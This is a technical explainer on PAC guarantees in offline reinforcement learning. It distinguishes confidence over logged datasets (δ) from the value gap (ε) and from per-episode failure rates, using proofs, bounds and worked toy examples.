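# Confidence over datasets and failure per episode in PAC guarantees for offline reinforcement learning

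## Offline reinforcement learning and the two numbers in a PAC guarantee

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program acts, its surroundings change, it receives a numerical reward, and it acts again. In offline reinforcement learning, the program can't experiment and has to learn from a fixed log of earlier decisions, such as hospital records or recordings of human driving. Researchers study this version because trial and error in a clinic or on a road is expensive and can hurt people.

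Theoretical guarantees for offline methods have a standard form, called PAC ("probably approximately correct"): with probability at least 1−δ, the learned policy is within ε of optimal. The probability is over the logged datasets the method might have received, and ε bounds how far the policy's average performance falls below the optimum. Neither δ nor ε is the rate at which individual runs of the policy fail, which needs its own definition and bound.

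### Episodes, values and logs

The standard model of the task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a table of probabilities for the next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives the example of a patient's vital signs as a state and the choice of a treatment as an action. A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random with fixed probabilities.

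An episode is one run of a policy from a starting state to the end of the task, over at most H steps. The return is the total reward collected in that episode. The value of the policy, V(π), is its average return over all the episodes it could produce:

V(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H]

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) defines a policy's value, V(π), as an average over the policy's random choices of action and the environment's random next states. If the starting state varies, the average also covers starting states. The best policy, π*, has the highest value, and the suboptimality gap of any other policy π is V(π*) − V(π).

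*Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses a gambling game as a test problem, and the game illustrates the difference between return and value. A player holds between 0 and 50 dollars and bets whole dollars on a coin that lands heads 45 percent of the time. The game ends when the player reaches 50 dollars, goes broke, or has made 100 bets, and only the 50-dollar state carries a reward. If that reward is 1 and is given once, the return of an episode is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and the value of a policy is its chance of winning. A player who starts with 25 dollars and bets all of it has a policy of value 0.45, although no single episode returns 0.45.

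The dataset D is a log of n past episodes, each a record of the states, actions and rewards in order. Some methods use n separate steps instead of whole episodes. The behaviour policy is the rule that chose the actions in the log, such as the prescribing habits of a hospital's doctors. Li and colleagues assume that one fixed behaviour policy produced all the episodes independently. Jin and colleagues assume less, allowing the data collector to change the policy along the way and even choose actions adversarially, as long as the rewards and next states come from the process being studied.

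A learning algorithm turns D into a learned policy, π̂. Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, defines a learning algorithm as a function that takes a sample and returns a hypothesis, and Jin and colleagues write their algorithm's output as Pess(D). Before anyone collects the data, D is random, so π̂ and its value are random too. A different month of hospital records might have led the same algorithm to a different treatment rule. Once the log exists and the algorithm has run, π̂ is a fixed rule with a fixed value, though nobody knows that value exactly. When Li and colleagues tried their method on the gambling game, they reported the mean and standard deviation of the gap over ten independent experiments. That spread illustrates, on a small scale, how chance variation in the data affects the learned policy.

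Most current offline guarantees rely on pessimism, which means choosing the policy with the best lower confidence bound on its value. Suppose each action's rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and the log contains action A 400 times, with an average reward of 0.60, and action B only 4 times, with an average of 0.90. A greedy learner picks B because its average is higher. But the standard error of an average shrinks with the square root of the count, so it is 0.05 for A and 0.50 for B. Subtracting two standard errors as a penalty gives a lower bound of 0.50 for A and −0.10 for B, so a pessimistic learner picks A. Jin and colleagues show why the greedy choice is unreliable. The action with the highest estimate is often one that the log hardly covers and that happened to do well there, so the learner tends to pick actions whose values it has overestimated. The penalty removes that effect,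 but it sometimes makes the learner pass over a rarely logged action that really was better. In longer tasks, the learner applies the same penalty at every state and step.

### Valiant's two errors

The (ε, δ) form predates its use in reinforcement learning and goes back to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), which defines what it takes for a machine to learn a concept from examples. A concept here is a rule that sorts cases into yes and no. Under this definition, the learner must, with high probability, produce a program that never answers yes wrongly and that misses only a small share of the true cases, weighted by how often they occur in nature.

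Valiant used a single adjustable parameter h, rather than separate ε and δ, and set both limits at 1/h. He did this to keep the results simple, and remarked that two independent parameters would be more precise. He illustrated how h sets both limits with an urn containing a very large number of marbles of S different types, from which a random sample is drawn to find nearly every type. With h = 100, a sample of 2h(S + ln h) marbles is large enough, or about 2,900 marbles for ten types. With probability above 99 percent, such a sample contains representatives of all but 1 percent of the marbles in the urn.

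The 1 percent of marbles is a share of the urn, so it also limits the chance that the next marble drawn will be of an unfamiliar type. The remaining 1 percent of probability is a share of all the samples one could have drawn. Someone who drew one of those unlucky samples may have missed types that make up far more than 1 percent of the urn, and the statement does not limit how much more.

In 1989, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues used separate letters for error (ε) and the probability of failure (δ) in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*. They treat the learner as a function of the sample and require that W, the set of samples on which its hypothesis has error above ε, have probability at most δ. In one example, the concept to learn is a man of medium build, represented by a rectangle on a chart of height against weight. The learner draws the smallest rectangle that contains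 all the positive examples, and (4/ε)·ln(4/δ) random examples suffice to meet the requirement. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is 480 men. With probability at least 99 percent over the choice of sample, the learned rectangle has at most a 5 percent chance of misclassifying a new man drawn at random from the same population.

In classification, ε is a failure rate per case. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains that a learner needs ε because perfect accuracy could require seeing every rare case. It also needs δ because even approximate accuracy is never certain, since the learner may by bad luck draw an unrepresentative sample.

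### How ε became a gap in average return

Steier credits Strehl, Li and Littman with carrying the framework over to sequential decisions. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC in his survey if, with probability at least 1−δ, it outputs a policy whose value is within ε of the best after a stated number of episodes. For a learner that works from a log, the condition reads:

Pr over D [ V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

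The role of δ is almost the same as before, limiting the probability of data that mislead the learner, but ε has a different meaning.

| | Learning to classify | Offline reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Data | n labelled examples | a log D of n episodes |
| What ε bounds | the probability of a wrong answer on one new example | the difference between two average returns, V(π*) − V(π̂) |
| Range of ε | 0 to 1 | 0 to H, in units of reward |
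| What δ bounds | the probability of a sample that leads to an error rate above ε | the probability of a log that leads to a gap above ε |

The third row shows most clearly that ε is no longer a probability. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each of 100 steps, ε can be 3, which is impossible for a failure rate. The guarantee then means that the learned policy collects on average at most 3 units less reward than the best policy.

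Even when returns are only 0 or 1, so that a policy's value is its probability of success, ε bounds how far the learned policy's failure rate can exceed that of π*, not the failure rate itself. The two are the same for Valiant's learner because it is compared with the true concept, which makes no mistakes, but π* may fail often. In the gambling game, the coin favours the house, so no betting scheme can raise the player's expected balance above the starting 25 dollars. A scheme that reaches 50 dollars with probability q has an expected final balance of at least 50q, so q is at most one half. Even the best policy therefore fails to reach 50 dollars in at least half of its games from that position, and so does a learned policy with a guarantee as strong as ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001.

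A very small δ is also less impressive than it looks, because it costs so little. Li and colleagues prove that their pessimistic method achieves a gap of at most ε, with probability above 1−12δ, once the number of logged episodes exceeds a constant times

H³ · S · C* · log(nH/δ) / ε²

S is the number of states. C* measures how badly the log matches the best policy. It is the largest ratio, over all steps, states and actions, of how often the best policy takes an action in a state to how often the behaviour policy does. The factor 12 does not matter, since one can start from a smaller δ. Halving ε quadruples the data required, but the confidence parameter δ appears inside a logarithm. For a log of 10,000 episodes of 100 steps, cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 raises the logarithm from 16.8 to 21.4, so a hundredfold drop in δ requires roughly a quarter more data. The extra data does not make the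 best policy itself less likely to fail.

### The failure probability of one episode

The number that a patient or a passenger would want starts from a named bad outcome. Going broke is one in the gambling game; in a hospital it might be a severe drug reaction. For a fixed policy π, the per-episode failure probability is

p(π) = Pr[ one episode of π ends in the bad outcome ]

and p̄ denotes an upper bound on it. For the player who stakes all 25 dollars at once, p(π) = 0.55.

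How much a value guarantee implies about p(π) depends on the reward. If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and the bad outcome is a game that ends without a win, then p(π) = 1 − V(π), and a value gap of at most ε means that the learned policy's failure probability is at most ε higher than the best policy's. If the reward instead records only whether a patient has recovered at discharge, two treatment policies can have equal values but very different rates of severe drug reactions during treatment. A guarantee about such an outcome requires including it in the reward or bounding its probability separately.

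Three sources of chance lie between the start of data collection and the end of a deployed episode:

- **The dataset.** The logged starting states, the behaviour policy's choices and the environment's responses all contribute to the draw of D. Some algorithms add randomness of their own at this stage. Li and colleagues' method for episodic tasks runs on a random subsample of the log, and the probability in their theorem covers that draw too.
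- **The policy's own choices.** A randomised policy may treat two identical patients differently. Pessimistic algorithms like the one Li and colleagues analyse usually output a policy with one definite action per state, and then this source disappears.
- **The environment during the episode.** The starting state varies, the same action in the same state can lead to different next states, and in some models the reward is noisy as well. In the gambling game this is the coin.

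The confidence parameter δ bounds the probability of drawing a bad dataset. V(π) and p(π) are averages over the policy's choices and the environment's responses, with the policy held fixed. Since π̂ depends on the dataset D, p(π̂) is random until the data are collected and fixed afterward. The choices and responses vary between episodes, but the same dataset underlies every episode. If that dataset was unlucky, the same poor policy runs each time until somebody replaces it.

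## What the probability in an offline bound ranges over

The confidence parameter δ enters an offline guarantee only through a condition on the logged data. In Jin and colleagues' theorem for pessimistic value iteration, the multi-step version of the learner that penalises actions rarely seen in the log, this condition is separate from the bound on values, so it is easy to see which kind of chance δ covers.

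### Pessimistic value iteration and its theorem

The algorithm works backwards from the last step, H, to the first. When it reaches step h, it already has a number V̂ₕ₊₁(s′) for every state s′ at the next step, a cautious estimate of the reward still to come from there. For each state s and action a it then needs the quantity

Bₕ(s, a) = E[ rₕ + V̂ₕ₊₁(sₕ₊₁), given state s and action a ]

This is the immediate reward plus the estimate for the next state, averaged over the environment's possible responses. The true average is unknown, so the algorithm computes an estimate B̂ₕ(s, a) from the log, for instance the mean over all records of action a in state s at step h. It then subtracts a penalty Γₕ(s, a) and limits the result to between 0 and H − h + 1, the most that the remaining steps can yield. In each state it picks the action with the highest result, and that result becomes V̂ₕ(s) for the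 next round.

The theorem requires the penalties to be wide enough. Jin and colleagues call Γ a ξ-uncertainty quantifier if

P_D( |B̂ₕ(s, a) − Bₕ(s, a)| ≤ Γₕ(s, a) for all s, a and h ) ≥ 1 − ξ

The paper's ξ is the confidence parameter δ. P_D is the joint distribution of the data-collecting process, so it covers all the randomness in how the dataset was collected. The event inside the brackets is the good event E, the set of datasets on which every estimate differs from the true value by at most its penalty.

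If Γ meets this condition, then on the good event the learned policy π̂ satisfies, for every starting state s,

V(π*; s) − V(π̂; s) ≤ 2 · Σₕ E_π*[ Γₕ(sₕ, aₕ) ]

where V(π; s) is the value of π from starting state s, and the sum adds up the penalties at steps 1 to H along the path of the best policy. Jin and colleagues specify that the expectation on the right runs over episodes of π* with the function Γ held fixed. The dataset stands still while the episodes vary. The episodes of the learned policy appear only inside V(π̂; s), which is already their average.

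In the theorem, "for every starting state" comes after the good event, so a single event covers all starting states. With δ = 0.05, at least 95 percent of the possible logs lead to a treatment rule for which the bound holds whatever condition a patient arrives in. A hospital that uses the learned rule on 10,000 patients therefore doesn't run a separate 5 percent risk of the bound failing with each patient.

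Only the penalties along the path of the best policy, π*, count towards the bound. When the current state and action determine the next state, Jin and colleagues show that each of these penalties is proportional to 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the log contains the best policy's action at that step. But π* is unknown, so we can't compute the bound from the log. Replacing it with a fixed ε requires assuming that the log covers the best policy's path well. Jin and colleagues add this coverage as a second event, allow each event a failure probability of ξ/2, and obtain a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n logged episodes.

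### The proof, from estimates to values

The proof starts with a concentration inequality, which limits how far an estimated average is likely to stray from the true one. The simplest is Hoeffding's inequality. For the mean of N independent quantities between 0 and H, the error exceeds

H · √( ln(2/δ′) / (2N) )

with probability at most δ′. Applying it here takes some care, because the estimate V̂ₕ₊₁ inside each average comes from the same log, and the terms are then no longer independent. Jin and colleagues handle this for linear models, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features, by proving the inequality for all the value functions that the algorithm could have produced. They also analyse a variant that splits the episodes into H groups and uses a different group for each step. The splitting restores independence and narrows the penalty by a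 factor of about √d, at the price of fewer records per estimate.

The next step is a union bound, which limits the probability that at least one of several errors occurs to the sum of their probabilities. With 50 states, 5 actions and 20 steps there are 5,000 estimates, so allowing each a failure probability of δ/5,000 keeps the total at or below δ. For δ = 0.05, the logarithm in Hoeffding's inequality rises from 3.7 to 12.2, which widens the margins by a factor of only 1.8. The unusual multiples of δ in published theorems also come from union bounds. In the episodic result of Li and colleagues, the counts in the random subsample account for 8δ of the total of 12δ.

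The outcome of these two steps is P_D(E) ≥ 1 − δ, and from here on the proof makes no further use of P_D. Take any dataset in E. The number that the algorithm assigns to an action is B̂ₕ − Γₕ, apart from the cut-off. Since B̂ₕ lies within Γₕ of Bₕ, this number is never above Bₕ and never more than 2Γₕ below it. Call the shortfall ιₕ, so that 0 ≤ ιₕ ≤ 2Γₕ. Jin and colleagues show that the gap of the learned policy is at most

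− Σₕ E_π̂[ ιₕ ] + Σₕ E_π*[ ιₕ ]

The first term can't be positive, because no shortfall is negative. The second term is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path, which completes the proof. Without the penalty, the first term could be large, because a greedy learner tends to pick overestimated actions. Because the shortfalls are non-negative, V̂₁(s) is also a lower bound on the learned policy's value, and some policy certificates are based on this bound.

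The averaging over episodes happens in the definitions, before any of these steps. Bₕ averages over the environment's responses at step h, and value averages over whole episodes. The concentration inequality therefore compares an estimated average with a true average, and the good event is also a statement about averages. The proof never bounds the chance that a single episode of π̂ goes badly. In the gambling game, even a policy with a gap of zero fails at least half the time from 25 dollars.

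### Datasets outside the good event

The theorem gives no bound for the remaining datasets, whose total probability is at most δ. With rewards between 0 and 1, every policy collects between 0 and H, so the gap on these datasets can be as large as H. In a task of 100 steps, a guarantee with ε = 3 and δ = 0.05 allows a gap of 100 on one dataset in twenty.

The bound can still hold when the good event E fails, because E is sufficient for the bound but not necessary. E fails if even one estimate out of thousands falls outside its margin, including an estimate for an action that neither the learned policy nor the best policy would take. δ is therefore an upper limit on the share of misleading logs, and the true share may be much smaller. Users can't tell which kind of log they have, because checking whether a dataset belongs to E requires the true averages Bₕ, which the log is used to estimate.

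### Guarantees averaged over datasets

Some papers bound the average gap over all the datasets that might have been drawn, and then no δ appears in the result. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, state the goal of offline learning in this form, as making

E_D[ V(π*) − V(π̂) ]

as small as possible. Their simplest case is the multi-armed bandit, a task with one state and one decision, such as choosing a single drug. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the log contains N records. Their pessimistic learner subtracts √(ln(2A/δ) / (2N(a))) from the average reward of action a, where A is the number of actions and N(a) the number of records of a, and an action with no records gets an estimate of 0 and a penalty of 1.

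They give the guarantee in both forms. With probability at least 1 − 2δ the gap is at most

2 · √( C* · ln(2A/δ) / N )

provided that N is at least 8C*·ln(1/δ). Here 1/C* is a lower limit on the best action's share of the records. When the learner uses δ = 1/N, the average gap over datasets is at most a constant times √(C* · ln(2NA) / N).

The first kind of bound converts to the second by simple arithmetic. If the gap is at most G on the good event and at most H on every other dataset, then

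E_D[gap] ≤ (1 − δ)·G + δ·H ≤ G + δH

For the 100-step task with G = 3, the added term is 5 when δ = 0.05, which is larger than the bound, but only 0.1 when δ = 0.001. Setting δ = 1/N makes the term negligible in the bandit. With 10 actions, C* = 2 and 10,000 records, the high-probability bound is 0.099, and its failure probability of 2/N adds 0.0002.

Converting a bound on the average gap back into a high-probability bound gives a weak result, because the average doesn't determine how the gap is spread across datasets. An average gap of 1 in a 100-step task could mean a gap of 1 on every dataset, or a gap of 100 on one dataset in a hundred and none on the rest. If we know only that the average gap is 3.1, we can conclude by Markov's inequality that the gap exceeds 62 on at most 5 percent of datasets (3.1 / 0.05 = 62). A theorem with an explicit δ is therefore more informative about the dataset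 than an averaged one.

One result of Rashidinejad and colleagues isolates the risk that comes from drawing the dataset. It assumes that the best action makes up more than half of the records on average and that the learner picks the most frequent action. If the best action has a majority in the dataset, the gap is zero, and otherwise it is at most 1. The average gap is therefore no larger than the probability of drawing a dataset in which the best action lacks a majority. Their bound on this probability falls exponentially with the number of records, N. If the best action accounts for 80 percent of the records on average, the bound is about 0.011 for 20 records and 0.000014 for 50.

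### Why δ is cheap and ε is expensive

Hoeffding's inequality also gives the relative price of the two parameters. To estimate one average of quantities between 0 and 1 to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent records. The requirements for two values of each parameter are:

| | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.10 | 185 records | 530 records |
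| ε = 0.05 | 738 records | 2,120 records |

Cutting δ by a factor of a thousand takes about 2.9 times as much data, while halving ε takes four times as much. With ε fixed, doubling the log from 185 to 370 records lowers δ from 0.05 to 0.0012.

The same exponential decay holds under much weaker assumptions about the log. In *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025) study logs that consist of one long run with correlated steps. They construct a cautious estimate of a policy's long-run average reward and prove that the probability of this estimate being too optimistic decays exponentially with the length of the log. They call this probability "out-of-sample disappointment". It is taken over the random draw of the log, not over later episodes.

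For full sequential tasks, the sample size that Li and colleagues prove sufficient also depends on δ only logarithmically and grows as 1/ε². Apart from constants and logarithms, it is the minimax rate, the amount of data that the best possible algorithm needs on the hardest problem in a given class, so the ε² is unavoidable. They show that with less data than some constant multiple of that rate, every algorithm has a gap of at least ε with probability at least 1/4 on some problem in the class. This lower bound fixes the failure probability at 1/4, so it does not establish how much data a smaller δ requires. In their experiments with the gambling game, the gap fell as the dataset size to the power −0.502, so halving the gap took almost exactly four times the data.

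A small δ has another drawback, which the sample-size formulas do not show. The learner uses δ to set its penalties, so changing δ can change the policy. For example, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the log has 400 records of one action, with an average reward of 0.60, and 100 records of a second, with an average of 0.70. Under Rashidinejad and colleagues' penalty with δ = 0.05, the lower bounds are 0.53 and 0.55, and the learner picks the second action. With δ = 0.00005, the bounds are 0.48 and 0.46, and it picks the first, although the data are the same and the second action still has the higher average. As δ approaches zero, the learner eventually chooses the action that appears most often in the log. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting of the penalty is optimal both for logs in which the best action dominates and for logs in which it is rare.

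Experimenters often use a smaller penalty than the proof requires. The theorem of Li and colleagues requires a sufficiently large constant in the penalty. They suggest 16 as an example but use 0.05 in their gambling experiments, which makes the main term of the penalty about 18 times smaller. The method did well in those runs, but the proof of the 1 − 12δ guarantee does not apply to penalties that small.

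### A failure probability that no algorithm removes

Zurek, Zamir and Chen (2025) prove in *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* that no algorithm can rule out bad failures in tasks that continue indefinitely, so δ is not just an artefact of the proof. A policy's value in these tasks is its long-run average reward per step, a number between 0 and 1. They construct families of decision processes in which, for every algorithm, there is at least one process where the learned policy falls more than 1/2 short of the best with probability at least δ over the draw of the dataset. This holds for every δ up to e⁻⁹, or about 0.0001.

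They explain the idea with a two-state process. State 1 gives a reward of 1 per step and state 2 gives none. Each state has an action "stay", which never changes the state, and an action "leave", which rarely does. The best policy stays in state 1 and leaves state 2. Suppose "leave" changes the state once in 10,000 attempts on average from state 1 and once in 100 from state 2, and the log contains 10,000 records of each action in state 1 and 100 of each in state 2. There is about a 13 percent chance that the log contains no change of state. The records of "stay" and "leave" are then identical within each state, and any algorithm that outputs one definite action per state has to guess.

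The worst guess is to leave state 1 and stay in state 2. This policy eventually enters state 2 and remains there, so its long-run reward is 0, while the best policy earns 1. Whatever rule an algorithm uses to break the tie, some labelling of the actions leads it to make this guess at least a quarter of the time, so it fails on at least about 3 percent of datasets. Randomising between actions helps in this small example because the policy would eventually return to state 1. Zurek and colleagues rule out this workaround by adding many copies of "stay" to state 2.

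More data on state 1 does not solve the problem, because for any number of records there is a process in which the slip is rarer still. The log lacks evidence of how to get back from state 2, where the best policy spends no time in the long run. The best policy needs T steps on average to return, and T is 100 in the example. The lower bound holds even if the log contains (T/6)·ln(1/δ) records of the best action in such states. For δ = 0.0001 that is about 154 records, and the chance that none of them contains a successful return is still 21 percent. The bound shows that the data requirement must grow to some extent with ln(1/δ), at least for continuing tasks, which the minimax result of Li and colleagues leaves open. If the log has on the order of T² records of these states, multiplied by a logarithm that includes 1/δ, Zurek and colleagues' own algorithm fails with probability at most 5δ,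 and its gap shrinks as the data on the other states grow. A smaller δ therefore still requires only logarithmically more data, but the extra records must cover the states that the best policy leaves and does not revisit in the long run.

The result does not carry over to short episodes. Zurek and colleagues point out that the rare slip hardly affects a policy's value over a finite horizon if episodes start in the rewarding state. In a 100-step version of the example that starts in state 1, the worst guess lowers the value by about half a unit out of 100, because the slip happens in about one episode in a hundred and removes about half of that episode's total reward on average.

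## Two worked examples and how the risks combine

The chance of drawing a misleading dataset can be large or small regardless of the chance that an episode fails. Two invented environments illustrate this, each with one decision per episode so that we can calculate both probabilities directly. In the first, the dataset is almost never misleading, but 1 percent of episodes fail. In the second, about one dataset in twenty is misleading, and every episode fails when the learner has trained on one.

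### Environment 1: reliable data and steady failures

A steady action always pays 0.90. A gamble pays 1 with probability 0.99 and otherwise pays 0, which is the bad outcome. The gamble pays 0.99 on average, so the best policy is to gamble. The log has 1,000 records of each action. The learner scores each action by its average payoff in the log minus the penalty of Rashidinejad and colleagues, which differs between actions only if their numbers of records differ. The two penalties are therefore equal, and the learner picks the action with the higher average.

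It misses the gamble only if the 1,000 gambles in the log average 0.90 or less, which is at least 0.09 below their true mean. Hoeffding's inequality, in its version for errors in one direction, limits the probability of this to

exp(−2 · 1,000 · 0.09²) = exp(−16.2) ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁸

The learned policy therefore has a gap of exactly zero with confidence above 1 − 10⁻⁶. The actual confidence is much higher, because a misleading log would need at least 100 losing gambles where we expect 10. A sharper inequality for such counts shows that the probability of this is below 10⁻⁶².

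The policy still fails in 1 percent of its episodes. The chance of at least one failure is 63 percent over 100 episodes and nearly 100 percent over 1,000. As in the gambling game, a longer log or a smaller δ would not lower this rate, because even the best policy fails this often. The rare misleading datasets actually prevent failures, because they lead the learner to the steady action, which never fails but has a gap of 0.09.

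Pessimism doesn't protect against these failures either. The penalty reflects uncertainty about an action's average return, not how much single returns vary. Suppose the log had only 100 records of the gamble and still 1,000 of the steady action, and the penalty used δ = 10⁻⁶. The gamble's lower bound would be at most 0.72, against 0.81 for the steady action, so the learner would always choose the steady action and no episode would fail. With about 240 records of the gamble, the learner typically switches to it. The extra data reduce the suboptimality gap from 0.09 to zero but raise the failure rate from zero to 1 percent.

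### Environment 2: all or nothing

The second task offers two actions, "left" and "right". Right always succeeds and gives a reward of 1, while left always fails and gives 0. Under the behaviour policy, each of the 29 episodes in the log contains "right" with probability only 0.1.

When each outcome is a success or a failure, a learner can use an exact binomial lower bound. This is the lowest success rate at which results at least as good as those in the log would have a probability of at least, say, 2.5 percent. One success in one attempt gives a lower bound of 0.025, and attempts with no successes give 0. An action that doesn't appear in the log also gets 0, the lowest possible success rate.

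If "right" occurs in the log even once, its lower bound is positive, the learner picks it, and every episode succeeds. If it never occurs, both lower bounds are 0. We assume that the learner breaks the tie in favour of the commoner action. It then goes left, and every episode fails. The probability of such a log is

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

A gap of zero therefore has a confidence of 95.3 percent here, against more than 99.9999 percent in environment 1.

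| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a misleading dataset | below 10⁻⁷ | 4.7% |
| Failure rate p(π̂) after any other dataset | 1% | 0 |
| Failure rate p(π̂) after a misleading dataset | 0 | 100% |
| Chance of at least one failure in 100 episodes | 63% | 4.7% |

The tie-break matters, but pessimistic learners generally favour the actions logged most often. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, remark that such an algorithm in effect trusts the preference of the dataset. This helps when a rarely logged action only looks good by chance, but it causes the failures in environment 2, where the rarely logged action really is the good one.

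A larger penalty makes this worse. With Rashidinejad and colleagues' penalty at δ = 0.05, the lower bound is −0.48 for a single record of "right" and −0.28 for 28 records of "left". The learner goes right only if the log contains "right" at least twice, and it fails on 19.9 percent of datasets. Their theorem does not rule this out, because it requires at least 240 records in this case. When the log contains "right" exactly once, both estimated averages are correct, so the dataset belongs to the good event, yet the policy still fails every time. The gap of 1 is within the bound, which is twice the penalty for "right", or 2.96 on such a log.

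*Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) contains a very similar construction, in which a learner starts from a log and updates its estimates over T more rounds. The best action has an average reward of 1 but does not appear in the log, and all the others yield 0. The pessimistic learner never tries the best action, so it receives no reward in any of the T rounds. Continued learning does not correct the mistake, because each round only adds another record of an action already estimated to be bad.

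A second construction in the same proof shows that a learner can fail even when its dataset includes records of the best action. One action always pays 0.5. The other pays 1/√m more on average, and the dataset contains m noisy records of it. If those records average less than 0.5, the learner chooses the fixed payment in every later round, because it collects no new data on the other action. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the probability of this is about 16 percent for every m of at least 4.

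### One hundred episodes with the same expected number of failures

Consider 100 episodes in environment 2, and compare them with 100 episodes that fail independently of each other with probability 4.7 percent.

| | One dataset for all 100 episodes | Independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Standard deviation of that number | 21 | 2.1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 4.7% | 99.2% |
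| Chance that all 100 fail | 4.7% | about 10⁻¹³³ |

To produce the right-hand column in environment 2, someone would have to draw a new log and learn a new policy before every episode. With one log, whichever policy the learner produces has a failure rate of either 0 or 100 percent over a long deployment, not 4.7 percent.

The all-or-nothing pattern depends on having a single state. Suppose a clinic treats 1,000 equally common kinds of patient, and each kind is its own copy of environment 2 with its own 29 records. The log then lacks the successful treatment for about 47 kinds, and for between 34 and 60 in roughly 95 percent of datasets. Rashidinejad and colleagues call this type of loss "missing mass" and give it a separate term in their bound for tasks with many states and one decision in each. Nearly every dataset now leads to a policy that fails in about 4.7 percent of episodes, and the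 chance of at least one failure among 100 random patients is about 99 percent. But a patient of a missed kind gets the failing treatment at every visit.

### One episode: from two probabilities to one

A two-level guarantee limits the two risks separately. With probability at least 1 − δ over datasets, the learned policy fails in at most a fraction p̄ of its episodes:

P_D( p(π̂) ≤ p̄ ) ≥ 1 − δ

This holds in environment 1 with p̄ = 0.01 and δ = 0, since neither action fails with probability above 0.01. In environment 2 it holds with p̄ = 0 and δ = 0.047. A bound ε on the value gap is not enough to determine p̄, which must be estimated separately from data on the bad outcome.

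Engineers have long used guarantees of this form in scenario optimisation, where they choose a design that meets its constraints in N randomly drawn scenarios. *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019) defines a design's violation probability as the chance that a new scenario breaks the constraints. This probability is itself random, because the design depends on the sample. In the simplest case, a convex problem with one adjustable quantity, the probability of drawing a sample whose design has a violation probability above ε is at most (1 − ε)^N. For ε = 0.1 and N = 29, this is 4.7 percent, the same number as in environment 2. But here ε does limit a failure rate per case, so for at least 95.3 percent of samples, a new scenario has at most a 10 percent chance of breaking the constraints. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (2016) uses "failure" to mean drawing a sample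 that leads to a design above the limit, rather than violating a constraint in a single scenario.

A marginal guarantee gives one probability, q, taken over the dataset and the new episode together. For a fixed dataset the new episode fails with probability p(π̂), so the probability over both is the average of p(π̂) over datasets:

P( the episode fails ) = E_D[ p(π̂) ] ≤ q

To get q from a two-level guarantee, we can split the datasets as for the average gap, with a worst case of 1 instead of H. If δ′ ≤ δ is the actual probability of a dataset with p(π̂) above p̄, the average is at most

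δ′ + (1 − δ′) · p̄ ≤ δ + (1 − δ) · p̄

The second step holds because moving probability from the better datasets to the worse ones can only raise the total. In environment 2 the rule gives 4.7 percent, which is exact. The rule also implies the simpler bound δ + p̄, which is nearly as tight when both numbers are small.

*When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (2026) proves the same rule for conformal prediction, a family of methods that output a range of values meant to contain the true answer with a chosen probability. If an event has probability at least 1 − δ, and the range contains the answer with probability at least 1 − p̄ when that event occurs, then the range contains the answer with overall probability at least (1 − δ)(1 − p̄). The probability that the range misses the answer is therefore at most δ + (1 − δ)p̄, the same bound as before.

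In the other direction, Markov's inequality applies to the failure rate as it did to the gap. For any threshold t,

P_D( p(π̂) > t ) ≤ q / t

A marginal risk of 1 percent thus allows a failure rate above 10 percent on up to one dataset in ten, and above 50 percent on up to one in fifty. Without further information, the inequality essentially cannot be improved. For example, a learner has a marginal risk of 1 percent if its policy fails just over half the time on nearly 2 percent of datasets and never fails on the rest.

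For some methods, far fewer datasets have high failure rates than Markov's inequality allows. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) explains that the standard conformal guarantees are marginal, with the probability taken over the training data and the test case together. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) adds that such a guarantee alone does not ensure a good success rate for most datasets. In split conformal prediction, a common variant, the success rate given the dataset follows a Beta distribution if the scores that the method ranks have no ties. With 99 calibration cases and a marginal failure rate of 10 percent, the failure rate given the dataset has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. It exceeds 20 percent on fewer than 1 percent of datasets, whereas Markov's inequality alone would allow up to half. Pessimistic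 reinforcement learning has no comparable property in general, and in environment 2 the failure rate is as spread out as it can be.

### Many episodes of one policy

Suppose that a policy runs for N episodes, that its dataset is fixed, and that the outcome of one episode does not affect the next. The chance of at least one failure is then 1 − (1 − p(π̂))^N. Combining this with the two-level guarantee as before gives

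P( at least one failure in N episodes ) ≤ δ + 1 − (1 − p̄)^N

In the bound δ + N·p̄, δ appears once, however many episodes follow, because the data is drawn only once. The second term grows with the number of episodes, N. The bound holds even if episodes influence each other, as when one patient infects the next, as long as each episode on its own fails with probability at most p̄.

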